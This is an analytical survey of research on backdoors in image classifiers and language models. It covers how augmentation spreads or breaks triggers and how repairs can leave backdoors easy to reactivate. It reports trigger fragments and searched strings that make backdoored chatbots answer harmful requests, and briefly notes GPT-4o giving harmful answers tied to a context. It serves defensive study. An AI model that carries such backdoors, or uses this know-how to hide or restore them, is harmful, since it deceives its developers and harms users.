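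The triggers of image networks can be very narrow when their position is fixed in training. Li and colleagues trained networks with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square two or three pixels in the test images cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. This is a little surprising, because these networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, also include position among the parameters that matter most to a backdoor attack, along with size, colour and poisoning rate.

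Li and colleagues probably made the trigger narrower by cropping their photographs before stamping them. The padded random crops shifted the photographs, but the square was always stamped in the same place. A developer who downloads stamped images and then crops them would shift the square too, so after ordinary training a trigger could well tolerate more than two or three pixels of movement.

Li and colleagues then trained networks on images in which the trigger square's position varied. They flipped the stamped images at random, shrank them by up to four pixels and padded them back to full size at a random position. For the tests below, they altered the clean training images in the same way. Otherwise only poisoned images would have had the black border left by padding, and the network might have learned it as a second trigger. The table gives the ASR for one of their two network types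 under different alterations of the test images.

| Trigger and training | Test image unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square, fixed place | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Solid square, moved in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square, fixed place | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint square, moved in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
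| Label-consistent, fixed place | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent, moved in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

For both kinds of square, the trigger clearly spread. When the square stayed in one place during training, flipping an image or shrinking it by four pixels almost always stopped the trigger, and shrinking it by two pixels stopped it more than half the time. These alterations made little difference when the square had moved during training. Shrinking an image by four pixels and padding it can put a corner square anywhere from zero to four pixels from each edge, the same area as in the cropping example.

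Altering inputs widens a trigger only if the alteration moves it. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the test images, even networks trained on a fixed square kept responding to it. At the strongest noise setting, accuracy on clean images fell to 36%, while the solid square's attack success rate stayed at 100%. Noise leaves the square visible and in the same place, so a network trained on noisy copies would probably not learn to respond to it in new positions.

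In the label-consistent attack, every poisoned image has its true label, and the attacker stamps images from one class only. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of that class, or 2.5% of the training set, compared with 25% for the solid square. The trigger is symmetrical, so flipping never stopped it. Moving the trigger during training reduced the attack's success rate on unaltered images from 95.6% to 86.0%, but raised it from 3.7% to 90.9% on images shrunk by four pixels. A developer who tested only the exact trigger would have measured a modest improvement, even though the network now responded to more variations of the trigger. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on unaltered images to the small number of poisoned images. The success rate on unaltered images fell further as they increased the range of movement, which supports their explanation.

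The region had a fairly clear edge. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than the four pixels used in training, the attack success rate fell sharply. They also trained networks with different ranges of shrinkage and tested them on images shrunk by four pixels. The attack success rate for the solid and faint squares rose from near zero to almost 100% as the training range approached four pixels.

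They also printed stamped images and photographed them from near and far, and photographed other stamped pictures that looked nothing like CIFAR-10. The network trained on moving squares classified all the photographs they show as "deer", while the ordinary backdoored network classified them correctly. They publish only a selection, so this is weak evidence of how often photographs would set off the trigger. But a camera also changes the light and the angle, which the training had not varied.

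Li and colleagues also examined which pixels most affected each network's answer. In the ordinary backdoored network, these pixels were mainly on the trigger when the image was unaltered, but mainly on the object when the image was shrunk. In the network trained on moving squares, they were on the trigger in both cases, so this training had evidently taught the network to detect the square after it moved.

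### A trigger that crops weaken and one that they strengthen

Tsipras and colleagues developed the label-consistent attack to get poisoned images past a human inspector, who would notice a horse labelled "deer". Stamping a patch on correctly labelled images did not work well. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a stamped frog as a frog, so it need not rely on the patch. They therefore made the frogs harder to recognise before stamping them, for example by adding small changes computed to mislead another network, which made the patch the easier clue.

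They then trained networks on these images with ordinary augmentation, using random flips and random crops of two pixels. Augmentation made the attack essentially ineffective when the patch was in one corner, but increased its success when there was a patch in all four corners, each mirrored to match.

The four-corner trigger survived because at least one corner patch stays whole whichever way the crop shifts the image, and a flip only swaps the left and right patches. This geometry does not fully explain why the one-corner trigger failed. If the developer pads the image by two pixels before cropping, 9 of the 25 possible shifts keep the whole corner patch, and the other 16 still keep part of it.

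The correct labels are a likely reason. If a crop damages the patch on a frog labelled "frog", the network can still learn to predict the label from the frog, even one that is hard to recognise, whereas it has no good way to predict "deer" from the rest of a picture of a horse. The loss therefore pushes the network less strongly towards the trigger when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. Many accidental triggers, like the grass under a cow, also come with acceptable labels, so the argument for widening may be weaker for them than for the deer classifier.

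Tsipras and colleagues suggest instead that the four-corner attack became more successful because augmentation makes the whole classification task harder, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger. They did not test this separately, but it challenges the case for removal, which assumes that altered pictures favour the real content because it takes up more of the image. Alterations could favour the trigger if they make the content harder to recognise but leave the trigger easy to detect.

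### Triggers that cover the whole image

A crop can remove the edge of a trigger that covers the whole picture, but not all of it. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) compared three label-consistent attacks on larger photographs in ten classes, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They trained a network for each attack, with and without random rotations, crops and flips. With augmentation, the ASR rose from 41.3% to 63.3% for a fixed pattern of faint random noise over the whole image. It fell from 15.0% to 10.5% for a 50×50 patch in the corner, and from 95.5% to 93.4% for their own trigger, a pattern that a separate network computed for each image.

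Luo and colleagues conclude that image-wide triggers are robust to these alterations. But robustness alone would explain a steady success rate better than a 22-point rise. Rotating and rescaling the noise changes the values of individual pixels, so the altered copies rarely match the original pattern. The network may have learned to respond to the grainy texture that all the copies share. If so, other random noise would also set off the behaviour, and the trigger region would have grown considerably. Luo and colleagues did not report a test with different noise. They also trained for only one pass through the data, so the size of the change may differ with longer training.

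A larger set of tests gives a more mixed result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, studied which images an attacker should choose to poison. As a baseline, they poisoned randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, usually 1% of the training set but 0.5% for the optimised pattern, and trained networks with various augmentations. The table gives the ASR for two types of network, averaged over five runs.

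| Trigger | VGG16, no augmentation | VGG16, crops and flips | ResNet-18, no augmentation | ResNet-18, crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 91.6% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Picture blended in at 15% strength | 79.5% | 82.7% | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Faint pattern generated for each image | 71.2% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| Pattern optimised to mislead a clean network | 84.4% | 97.9% | 84.0% | 97.9% |

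Crops and flips made the three image-wide triggers more successful and the patch slightly less so. On a third type of network, however, only the optimised pattern clearly improved. The effect also depended on the kind of augmentation. Random rotation left the optimised pattern's success at 84.4% on VGG16 and slightly lowered it on the other two networks. Random colour changes reduced the blended picture's success on VGG16 from 79.5% to 75.8%. Augmentation can therefore strengthen image-wide triggers, but it does not do so reliably.

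The result for the optimised pattern also needs some caution. An attacker computes such a pattern to mislead a network that has no backdoor, so part of its success may have nothing to do with the poisoned examples. Luo and colleagues measured this for their own computed triggers. The version with a 95.5% ASR on the backdoored network also produced the attacker's label for 45.7% of images on a clean network. A rise in such a pattern's ASR therefore partly reflects how easily the network is misled in general.

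### Faint triggers and strong ones

Augmentation can also change how strong a trigger looks, for example by altering brightness or contrast. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, studied the effects of making a trigger stronger or weaker in use than in training. They tested 13 triggers from seven attacks and varied one property of each, such as its opacity or size.

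In most cases, networks trained on a faint trigger also responded to stronger versions of it, while networks trained on a strong trigger did not respond to faint versions. The figures below are attack success rates (ASR) for a square trigger on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
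| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

The trigger region therefore extends a long way towards stronger triggers but only a short way towards weaker ones. The same pattern appeared in other experiments. Li and colleagues used a grey square as a trigger, and it worked less well when they darkened it but just as well when they brightened it. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with a barely visible trigger and then tested them with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost every time.

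Training on a mixture of strengths widened the region further. When Lin and colleagues trained on a single opacity and tested over the whole range, the highest worst-case ASR was 10.6%. They then gave half of the poisoned images a square at an opacity of 0.1, which is too faint to plant a backdoor by itself. The worst case rose to 92.8% when the other half had an opacity of 0.7, and to 67.0% when the other half had full opacity. (The paper's abstract gives the 92.8% for the mixture with full opacity, but its results table does not.) The stronger examples seem to have helped the network learn the faint ones. An augmentation that randomly fades images could create a similar mixture from a trigger of a single strength.

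Changing a trigger's size had less predictable effects than changing its opacity. On photographs of faces, a network trained on a white ring 8 pixels wide gave the attacker's label to 95% of images with a 10-pixel ring, but to only 33% with a 12-pixel ring. When the trigger was a fan-shaped flower, a network trained on the 8-pixel version gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of images with a 14-pixel version. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap, because a larger ring covers few of the pixels that a smaller ring covers.

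Lin and colleagues also tested RAB, Weber and colleagues' method of training many networks on noisy copies of the data. It reduced the ASR by 80% when the square's opacity in training was 0.3. At an opacity of 0.5, strong versions of the square still succeeded more than 98% of the time. This agrees with the argument from the loss. Noise that hides a faint square breaks its link with the label, but if the square remains visible, training on the noisy copies still reinforces the unwanted answer.

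### From deliberate attacks to ordinary augmentation

Most of these experiments were designed to help an attacker, which is not why developers crop images. But the network learns only from the altered images and their labels, so the aim doesn't affect what it learns. In Li and colleagues' tests with moving squares, both the clean and the poisoned images went through the same random flips and shrinking. A developer who unknowingly used that augmentation on a poisoned dataset would carry out the same training, so the experiment directly tests what ordinary augmentation of that kind would do.

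The experiment still differs from typical practice in two ways that make widening easier than it would be if a developer cropped a dataset with a few hundred poisoned images. First, shrinking and padding never cuts off the square, whereas the standard crop removes a corner patch entirely in 40% of copies and damages it in another 30%. Second, the 25% poisoning rate is very high.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested a setup closer to ordinary practice. They stamped a patch on 500 images, and the simulated victim then trained with random crops and flips. The patch still succeeded on 91.6% of test images for VGG16, so the augmentation did not remove the trigger. They tested the trigger only in its original form, so the result doesn't directly show whether it had widened.

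The figure does suggest some widening, however. If their crops used the usual four-pixel border, only one copy in 81 kept the patch in its original place, and half of those copies were then flipped. The network would have trained on only about three images per pass with the patch exactly where the test put it. A success rate above 90% is hard to explain unless the network also learned from the shifted copies, in which case it probably responds to shifted patches too. A simple, direct test would be to train two networks on the same stamped images, one with random crops and one without, and map the success rate by patch position for both. Li and colleagues drew such a map for networks trained on a fixed square.

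Triggers designed for a particular augmentation are a poor guide to triggers in general. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) examined an augmentation in which an image generator produces new training pictures. Most existing label-consistent attacks became weaker on average, with a drop of 14.84% for one called COMBAT. An attack designed for this augmentation succeeded almost perfectly on two datasets, and 39.9% of the time on a collection of car photographs with 196 classes. A generator redraws the picture and may not reproduce a small pattern in it. A trigger not designed to survive this would often be missing from the new copies, so the network would learn nothing about it from them.

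A network that learned an accidental trigger from augmented data must have found a feature that the alterations often preserve. For example, it might use grass to recognize cows, because a cropped or mirrored picture of a cow usually still has some grass in it. Such a feature probably has a wide trigger region from the start, so further training with the same alterations might change little.

Adversarial training, a form of training for invariance, avoids the problem by searching for the small change to each image that most increases the network's loss, then training on the changed image with its original label. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) compared adversarial and ordinary training on poisoned data. At every level of poisoning tested, from 5% upwards, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

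The label stayed the same in this case too, so keeping the label is not enough to widen a trigger. The trigger also has to survive in the altered copies. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training images and the ordinary one misclassified 1%, so the adversarially trained network had probably not learned the attacker's label on most of the poisoned images. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to an image, which could disguise the trigger on poisoned images or imitate it on clean ones, whereas a random crop does this only by chance.

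### How predictable the widening is

Someone who knows both the trigger and the augmentation can predict much of the widening. In the example, the crop and flip produce 50 positions for the patch, all of which can be listed in advance. ASR falls sharply beyond a shrinkage of four pixels, which suggests that the region where the trigger works ends close to the limit of the range used in training.

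Networks also responded to trigger changes outside the training range. The network trained on moving squares responded to photographs of printed images, although training had not varied the camera angle or lighting. Networks trained on a faint square responded to a solid one. A trigger region can also be wide without deliberate invariance training. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers repeatedly searched a network with a single 3×3 trigger for patterns that set off its backdoor. The patterns they found formed a continuous set rather than a single point.

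A developer usually doesn't know the trigger and so can't list its new positions, but can at least test flipped, shifted and faded versions of any suspected trigger, because the augmentation is known. Such a test would have caught the label-consistent attack, whose success fell on the original images and rose on the shrunken ones.

A wider region may also make a hidden trigger easier to find. Lin and colleagues trained networks with squares of different opacities, then ran FeatureRE, a tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger from a finished network and flags the network as backdoored if its score is below −0.75. A network trained at an opacity of 0.4, which responds to a wide range of trigger strengths, scored −0.93. One trained at full opacity, which responds to a narrower range, scored −0.57, so FeatureRE did not flag it. This comparison concerns the trigger's strength, and the result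 might not hold for its position. If it does, augmentation that spreads a trigger would give an attacker more ways to set it off but also make it easier for a defender to find.

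## The case that the trigger goes and the behaviour stays

For a backdoor to work, the model has to recognise the trigger, and then something inside it has to turn that recognition into the unwanted answer. Training could stop the model from recognising one trigger but leave the second step intact, so a different input could still set off the same behaviour.

### The backdoor direction

An image classifier turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called *features*, and its last layer turns the features into a score for each class. The networks that Abad and colleagues studied use 512 features, so each image corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

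Abad and colleagues average the features of many correctly classified images, then add the trigger to the same images and average again. The *backdoor direction* is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖₂

The score of the attacker's class is w·φ + b, where φ is the list of features, w is the class's list of weights and b is a constant. If an input moves the features a distance c along d, the score changes by c × (w·d). For example, if w·d is 2 and a square in the corner moves the features by 5, the square adds 10 to the score. A repair could make the square move the features by only 0.2, so that it adds 0.4, but another pattern that moves them by 5 would still add 10. If the repair instead cut w·d to nearly zero, no pattern could raise the score much by moving the features along d.

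To test d, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images along it without changing any pixels. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. Moving along d is therefore enough to produce the attacker's class. But every classifier recognises a class using directions that raise its score, so this result does not show that d is specific to the backdoor.

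### Other patterns that produce the attacker's label

Abad and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in two types of network, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They used CIFAR-10 and two similar collections with more classes, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images. They then tried three repairs:

- BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes it to imitate a network trained on clean data.
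- Trigger-aware unlearning fine-tunes it on images that carry the trigger but have their correct labels.

After each repair, they searched for small changes to each image that would produce the attacker's label and move the features along the direction d. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the original trigger and of the changes they found, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

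| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Searched, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Searched, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Picture blended in | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that alternative triggers succeed over 90% of the time, but the rates after these two repairs were 63% to 87%. Trigger-aware unlearning also reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except when the trigger was different for each image, but patterns found by search often remained highly effective.

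An attacker can put the same ordinary trigger, such as a white square, on any image, but Abad and colleagues computed a new alternative pattern for each image and each network. They leave open whether a single alternative pattern would work on many images.

### The missing comparison with clean networks

Such a search can also fool clean networks, so these success rates need to be compared with the rates on clean networks. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which produced the attacker's label at chance level. They did not run the search on clean networks, so some of its success may reflect fragility that clean networks share.

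They argue that movement along d identifies the backdoor, since an ordinary attack could produce the same label without moving along d. But in their own analysis of the last layer, they found that d mainly raises the score of the attacker's class, so any successful push towards that class may move the features partly along d, even in a clean network. A search that ignored d also did about as well as the one that used it. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks, with the largest changes allowed, it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other.

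Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, made the missing comparison with clean networks. They used a similar search, looking for one small change to the original trigger that would make it work again on many images. The table gives the search's average success over their attacks and repairs, and its success on clean networks.

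| Network and data | Clean network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% |

Repaired networks were easier to fool than clean ones in every case, so something of the backdoor probably remained. But the search also fooled clean networks on most images. The 85% rate for a clean ResNet-18 is close to the highest rates Abad and colleagues found after BAN and NAD. The two searches differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but ordinary fragility could explain much of Abad and colleagues' result.

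Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the repaired networks. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images across networks. Their *backdoor existence coefficient* is

BEC = (1/N) Σ_l (S_l(D, A) − S_l(C, A)) / (S_l(A, A) − S_l(C, A))

A is the backdoored network, D is the repaired network and C is a clean network. S_l is the similarity of two networks' activity in layer l, and N is the number of layers. The score is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the unrepaired network. Many repaired networks scored high even though the trigger's ASR was near zero, and the search generally worked better on networks with higher scores. Scores were lower for three repairs whose objectives resemble adversarial training, a form of invariance training.

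A high score still does not prove that the behaviour survives, because a network can detect a square in the corner without using it to choose the label. Its neurons would then look much as they did before the repair.

Before these experiments, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) had already described how a backdoor makes a network vulnerable to other triggers, in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They built alternative triggers from colours and cropped pieces of computed images, without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. In their user study, people could easily use the method to tell whether a classifier had been poisoned. This suggests that poisoned networks have a weakness that clean ones lack, at least before repair.

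### How quickly a backdoor returns

Retraining is a cleaner test than searching. If a repair has removed a backdoor, the network should be about as slow to learn it again as a network that never had it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues retrained repaired image networks for five passes through 1,000 images. The 1,000 images included a few poisoned ones, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor.

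Clean networks barely learned the backdoor from so few examples, but networks repaired by the standard methods quickly recovered it. The attack success rate returned to an average of about 82% in networks repaired by pruning neurons and about 85% in those repaired by fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the repairs left much of the backdoor in place, because the clean networks received the same retraining.

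Min and colleagues also searched for small changes to images that would reactivate the backdoor. The first changes they found also caused clean networks to misclassify images, so they added a penalty for changes that did the same to a thoroughly repaired network, which stood in for a clean one. With this penalty, the changes raised the ASR on repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points. They worked on images that already carried the original trigger, and rarely altered the output for images without the trigger or for clean networks. This shows that the changes exploited something specific to the backdoored networks, a conclusion that Abad and colleagues' experiment could not support.

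One repair did last, in which Min and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, much as in trigger-aware unlearning. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and retraining on poisoned images raised it only to 2.2%.

An experiment on the repaired networks' weights is consistent with this result. Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original and measured the mixture's attack success rate (ASR). After the standard repairs, the ASR passed 20% once the original made up more than half of the mixture. After training on the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the original made up over 80%.

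Abad and colleagues found that the same general kind of training left other triggers working, but they used a different test, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict this one. They tested whether any computed pattern could produce the attacker's label, and many clean networks would fail that test too. Min and colleagues tested whether the original trigger was easy to restore, so their retraining result is better evidence about the original backdoor. It suggests that a developer who knows the exact trigger can largely remove the learned link between trigger and label, but it doesn't show whether quite different triggers would still work.

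### Words that were never triggers

Language models allow a more natural test, because researchers can try other words without computing a pattern for each input. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make chatbots answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. They then replaced each trigger with ten fragments of it and tried these on 50 harmful requests. The table shows how often two of the chatbots complied.

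| Words added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (original trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "BadM" | 32% | 48% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (original trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "Current year: 2024" (original trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

Each figure comes from only 50 requests, so differences of about ten points could easily be chance. But several fragments clearly worked, some about as well as the whole trigger. A developer who trained a model to ignore "Discussing OpenAI" might therefore leave it responding to "OpenAI".

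All of these words are close to the original trigger, so the experiment shows a wide trigger region around that phrase but does not show that unrelated words produce the same behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues also did not compare the fragments with a random word or with a model that had no backdoor. Those comparisons are needed because training a chatbot to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general. The low rate for "gic" in Qwen2.5 suggests that this model still refused most requests without the trigger, so the 48% for "BadM" is probably a real response to the fragment. In Llama-2, no fragment of any trigger had a rate below 30%, so a general weakening could account for some of its answers.

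Li, Han and colleagues then used an automated search for short strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. Most of the strings it found looked like gibberish and had no connection with the original triggers. On 712 harmful requests, they worked about as well as the triggers:

| Model | Original triggers | Searched strings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
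| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 67.2% |

The close match is less surprising because the researchers kept only strings that had reached at least 90% of the original trigger's success on a smaller set of requests. Their search also builds on a method for making ordinary chatbots drop their refusals, so the strings might have worked even without the poisoning. That explanation is less likely because the strings were only three tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), which gave the search little room. Running the same search on the models before poisoning would have tested it directly.

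The repair gives better evidence that the searched strings and the original triggers share a route. Li, Han and colleagues used the strings to identify about 0.1% of the neurons, then greatly reduced those neurons' influence. The average success rate fell from 65.2% to 2.5% for the original triggers, and to 2.9% for the searched strings. Both therefore seem to depend on some of the same neurons, but these could be neurons that any successful request for harmful material needs, rather than ones that the backdoor created.

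### When unlearning one trigger suppresses others

If several triggers work through the same mechanism, training a model to ignore one of them might also disable the rest. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six language models from three families and eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

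To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and kept each text's normal continuation. They trained the model on these texts for 20 steps, then tested all eight backdoors. A control run on ordinary text without triggers left the backdoors working, so further training alone does not explain the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the German, capitals and lower-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, although the model had seen no corrected examples of the French trigger. The developers of the Gaperon models had planted French and German backdoors during the original training, and removing one also removed the other. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both the French and German backdoors.

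Bouger and colleagues measured how similar two removals were inside the model. They took texts containing trigger b and recorded how much each component's activity changed when they trained the model to ignore that trigger. They did the same after training it to ignore another trigger, b′, and compared the two sets of changes:

CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ | s_ℓ(b′) − s_ℓ(b) |

Here s_ℓ(b′) is the average change in component ℓ after removing b′, and s_ℓ(b) is the average change after removing b, both measured on texts containing trigger b. The components are the model's attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP layers, which process each word's information. A small distance means the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts.

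When the distance was small, trigger b had usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

This measure describes the transfer better than it explains it. If training on another trigger silences b, the model's activity on texts containing b will come to resemble its activity after b's own removal. The distance compares only how much each component changes, so two removals could score as similar even if they change the components in different ways. A developer also cannot calculate it for an unknown trigger, because the calculation requires texts containing the trigger.

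Removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose attack success rate stayed close to 100% on average in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did affect some of the others, so transfer in one direction does not guarantee transfer in the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

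All eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words in the middle of a text. As a partial check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French backdoor, which suggests that a shared form is not the whole explanation. However, removing the French backdoor barely affected the emoji trigger.

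### Whether a shared route helps the defender

When several triggers share a route to the behaviour, training that changes the route can weaken all of them, but training that changes only how the model recognises one trigger can leave the others working. The usual training loss does not distinguish between these changes, because both give the right answer on the known trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that more examples of the trigger and a higher learning rate both increased the repair's transfer to other triggers. Training with fewer examples or a lower learning rate may therefore disable only the known trigger.

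*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it, which should also remove unknown backdoors that share its internal mechanisms. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly reports that adding auxiliary data to a model and then removing its effects eliminates earlier backdoors. Planting a backdoor gives the training something to undo. A model already ignores most random phrases, so training it to ignore one more would probably change very little.

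Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor that shares little with the ones defenders usually plant. The transfer results also rest mainly on the attack success rate of known triggers. A suppressed trigger might still be easy to restore, as it was in many of the image networks that Min and colleagues repaired. Retraining the language models on a few poisoned examples would show whether the transfer removes backdoors or only suppresses them.

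In some cases, the defender should not remove the whole route from trigger to behaviour. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language-switching triggers largely use the attention heads that normally control a model's output language. Deleting those heads could damage the model's ability to write French when a user asks for it. The defender then needs to keep the ability but stop the trigger from activating it, which is harder to verify than the absence of the ability.

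Only some of these repairs are invariance training. Trigger-aware unlearning, Min and colleagues' training on the real trigger and Bouger and colleagues' removal runs are, because they teach a model to give its normal answer whether or not the trigger is present. BAN and NAD are other kinds of fine-tuning, and Li, Han and colleagues' method is a form of pruning. The failures of fine-tuning and pruning show that a backdoor can survive even when ASR is low, so a low ASR after any kind of training doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. But these failures don't show how often invariance training leaves a backdoor behind.

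The most encouraging results come from training on a known trigger, which most developers do not have. Ordinary crops or rewordings of clean data would rarely include the trigger, and Bouger and colleagues' control run suggests that training without triggers can leave backdoors fully working. Some attention heads can also still carry misleading cues after consistency training. A behaviour tied to a broad context, such as the harmful answers GPT-4o gave when a user mentioned fishing, may have no exact phrase for the developer to train against.

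## Does paraphrasing break a text trigger or teach its meaning?

A developer who does not know a trigger's exact words can still paraphrase every text, which language models have made easy. Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so it should disable a trigger that depends on particular words but not one that depends on meaning. Paraphrasing during training could also broaden the trigger, because a model that sees many wordings with the same unwanted answer may learn to respond to the meaning they share.

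### Four kinds of text trigger

| Kind of trigger | Example | What a faithful paraphrase does |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | "cf" or "tq", inserted anywhere in a review | Usually drops it, because it adds nothing to the meaning |
| Fixed sentence | "I watch this 3D movie", inserted in a review | Changes the words but may keep the statement |
| Syntax or style | A set order of clauses, or biblical English | Keeps it unless the paraphraser also changes structure or tone |
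| Meaning | A user's remark about being pregnant | Keeps it |

In a syntax trigger, the least familiar of these, the attacker rewrites each poisoned text to fit an unusual sentence template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. In *I Know Your Triggers*, Gao, Stokes and colleagues give an example in which "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match" becomes "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited". No single word identifies the trigger, and a paraphraser that only swaps synonyms will leave the template in place.

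Real paraphrases do not always follow the table. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier with the meaningless trigger "mostly fixer embodiment conscience". When ChatGPT reworded a book review containing this phrase, it treated the phrase as part of the message and recommended the book for "fixing your conscience". Names are also hard to remove, because a faithful paraphrase of a film review will normally keep a trigger such as "James Bond".

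### Paraphrasing each input before the model answers

ParaFuzz is a method for catching triggered inputs while a text classifier is in use. It compares the classifier's label for a text with its label for a paraphrase. If F is the classifier, G the paraphraser and p the instruction given to the paraphraser, the defender rejects a text x when

F(x) ≠ F(G(p, x))

A clean review should stay positive or negative when reworded. A triggered review should return to its true label if the paraphrase has removed the trigger. Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and found that the result depended heavily on the instruction, so most of the method is a search for a good one:

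1. The defender starts with a small set of clean texts and runs a tool that looks for words that push them to the wrong label. These substitute triggers differ substantially from the real one, but they give the defender triggered texts to practise on.
2. The defender writes several instructions. Each begins "Paraphrase these sentences and make them" and ends with a style.
3. GPT-3.5 rewords the practice texts under each instruction. An instruction scores well if the label changes for triggered texts and stays the same for clean ones.
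4. ChatGPT produces variants of the best instruction by changing its keywords, copying its structure or altering words at random. The defender keeps a variant if it scores higher or works on a triggered text that every earlier instruction missed.
5. When the score is high enough, the defender uses the winning instruction on every incoming text.

Yan and colleagues tested four attacks, each on a different dataset. In the table, recall is the share of triggered texts that the method rejected, precision is the share of rejected texts that were triggered, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The first row averages 24 backdoored classifiers. ONION is an older defence that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more natural.

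| Trigger | Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | ONION's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, words or phrases | Amazon reviews | 94.0% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.6% |
| The rare word "cf" | IMDB film reviews | 96.7% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Style | SST-2 film reviews | 91.1% | 88.2% | 89.6% | 57.7% |
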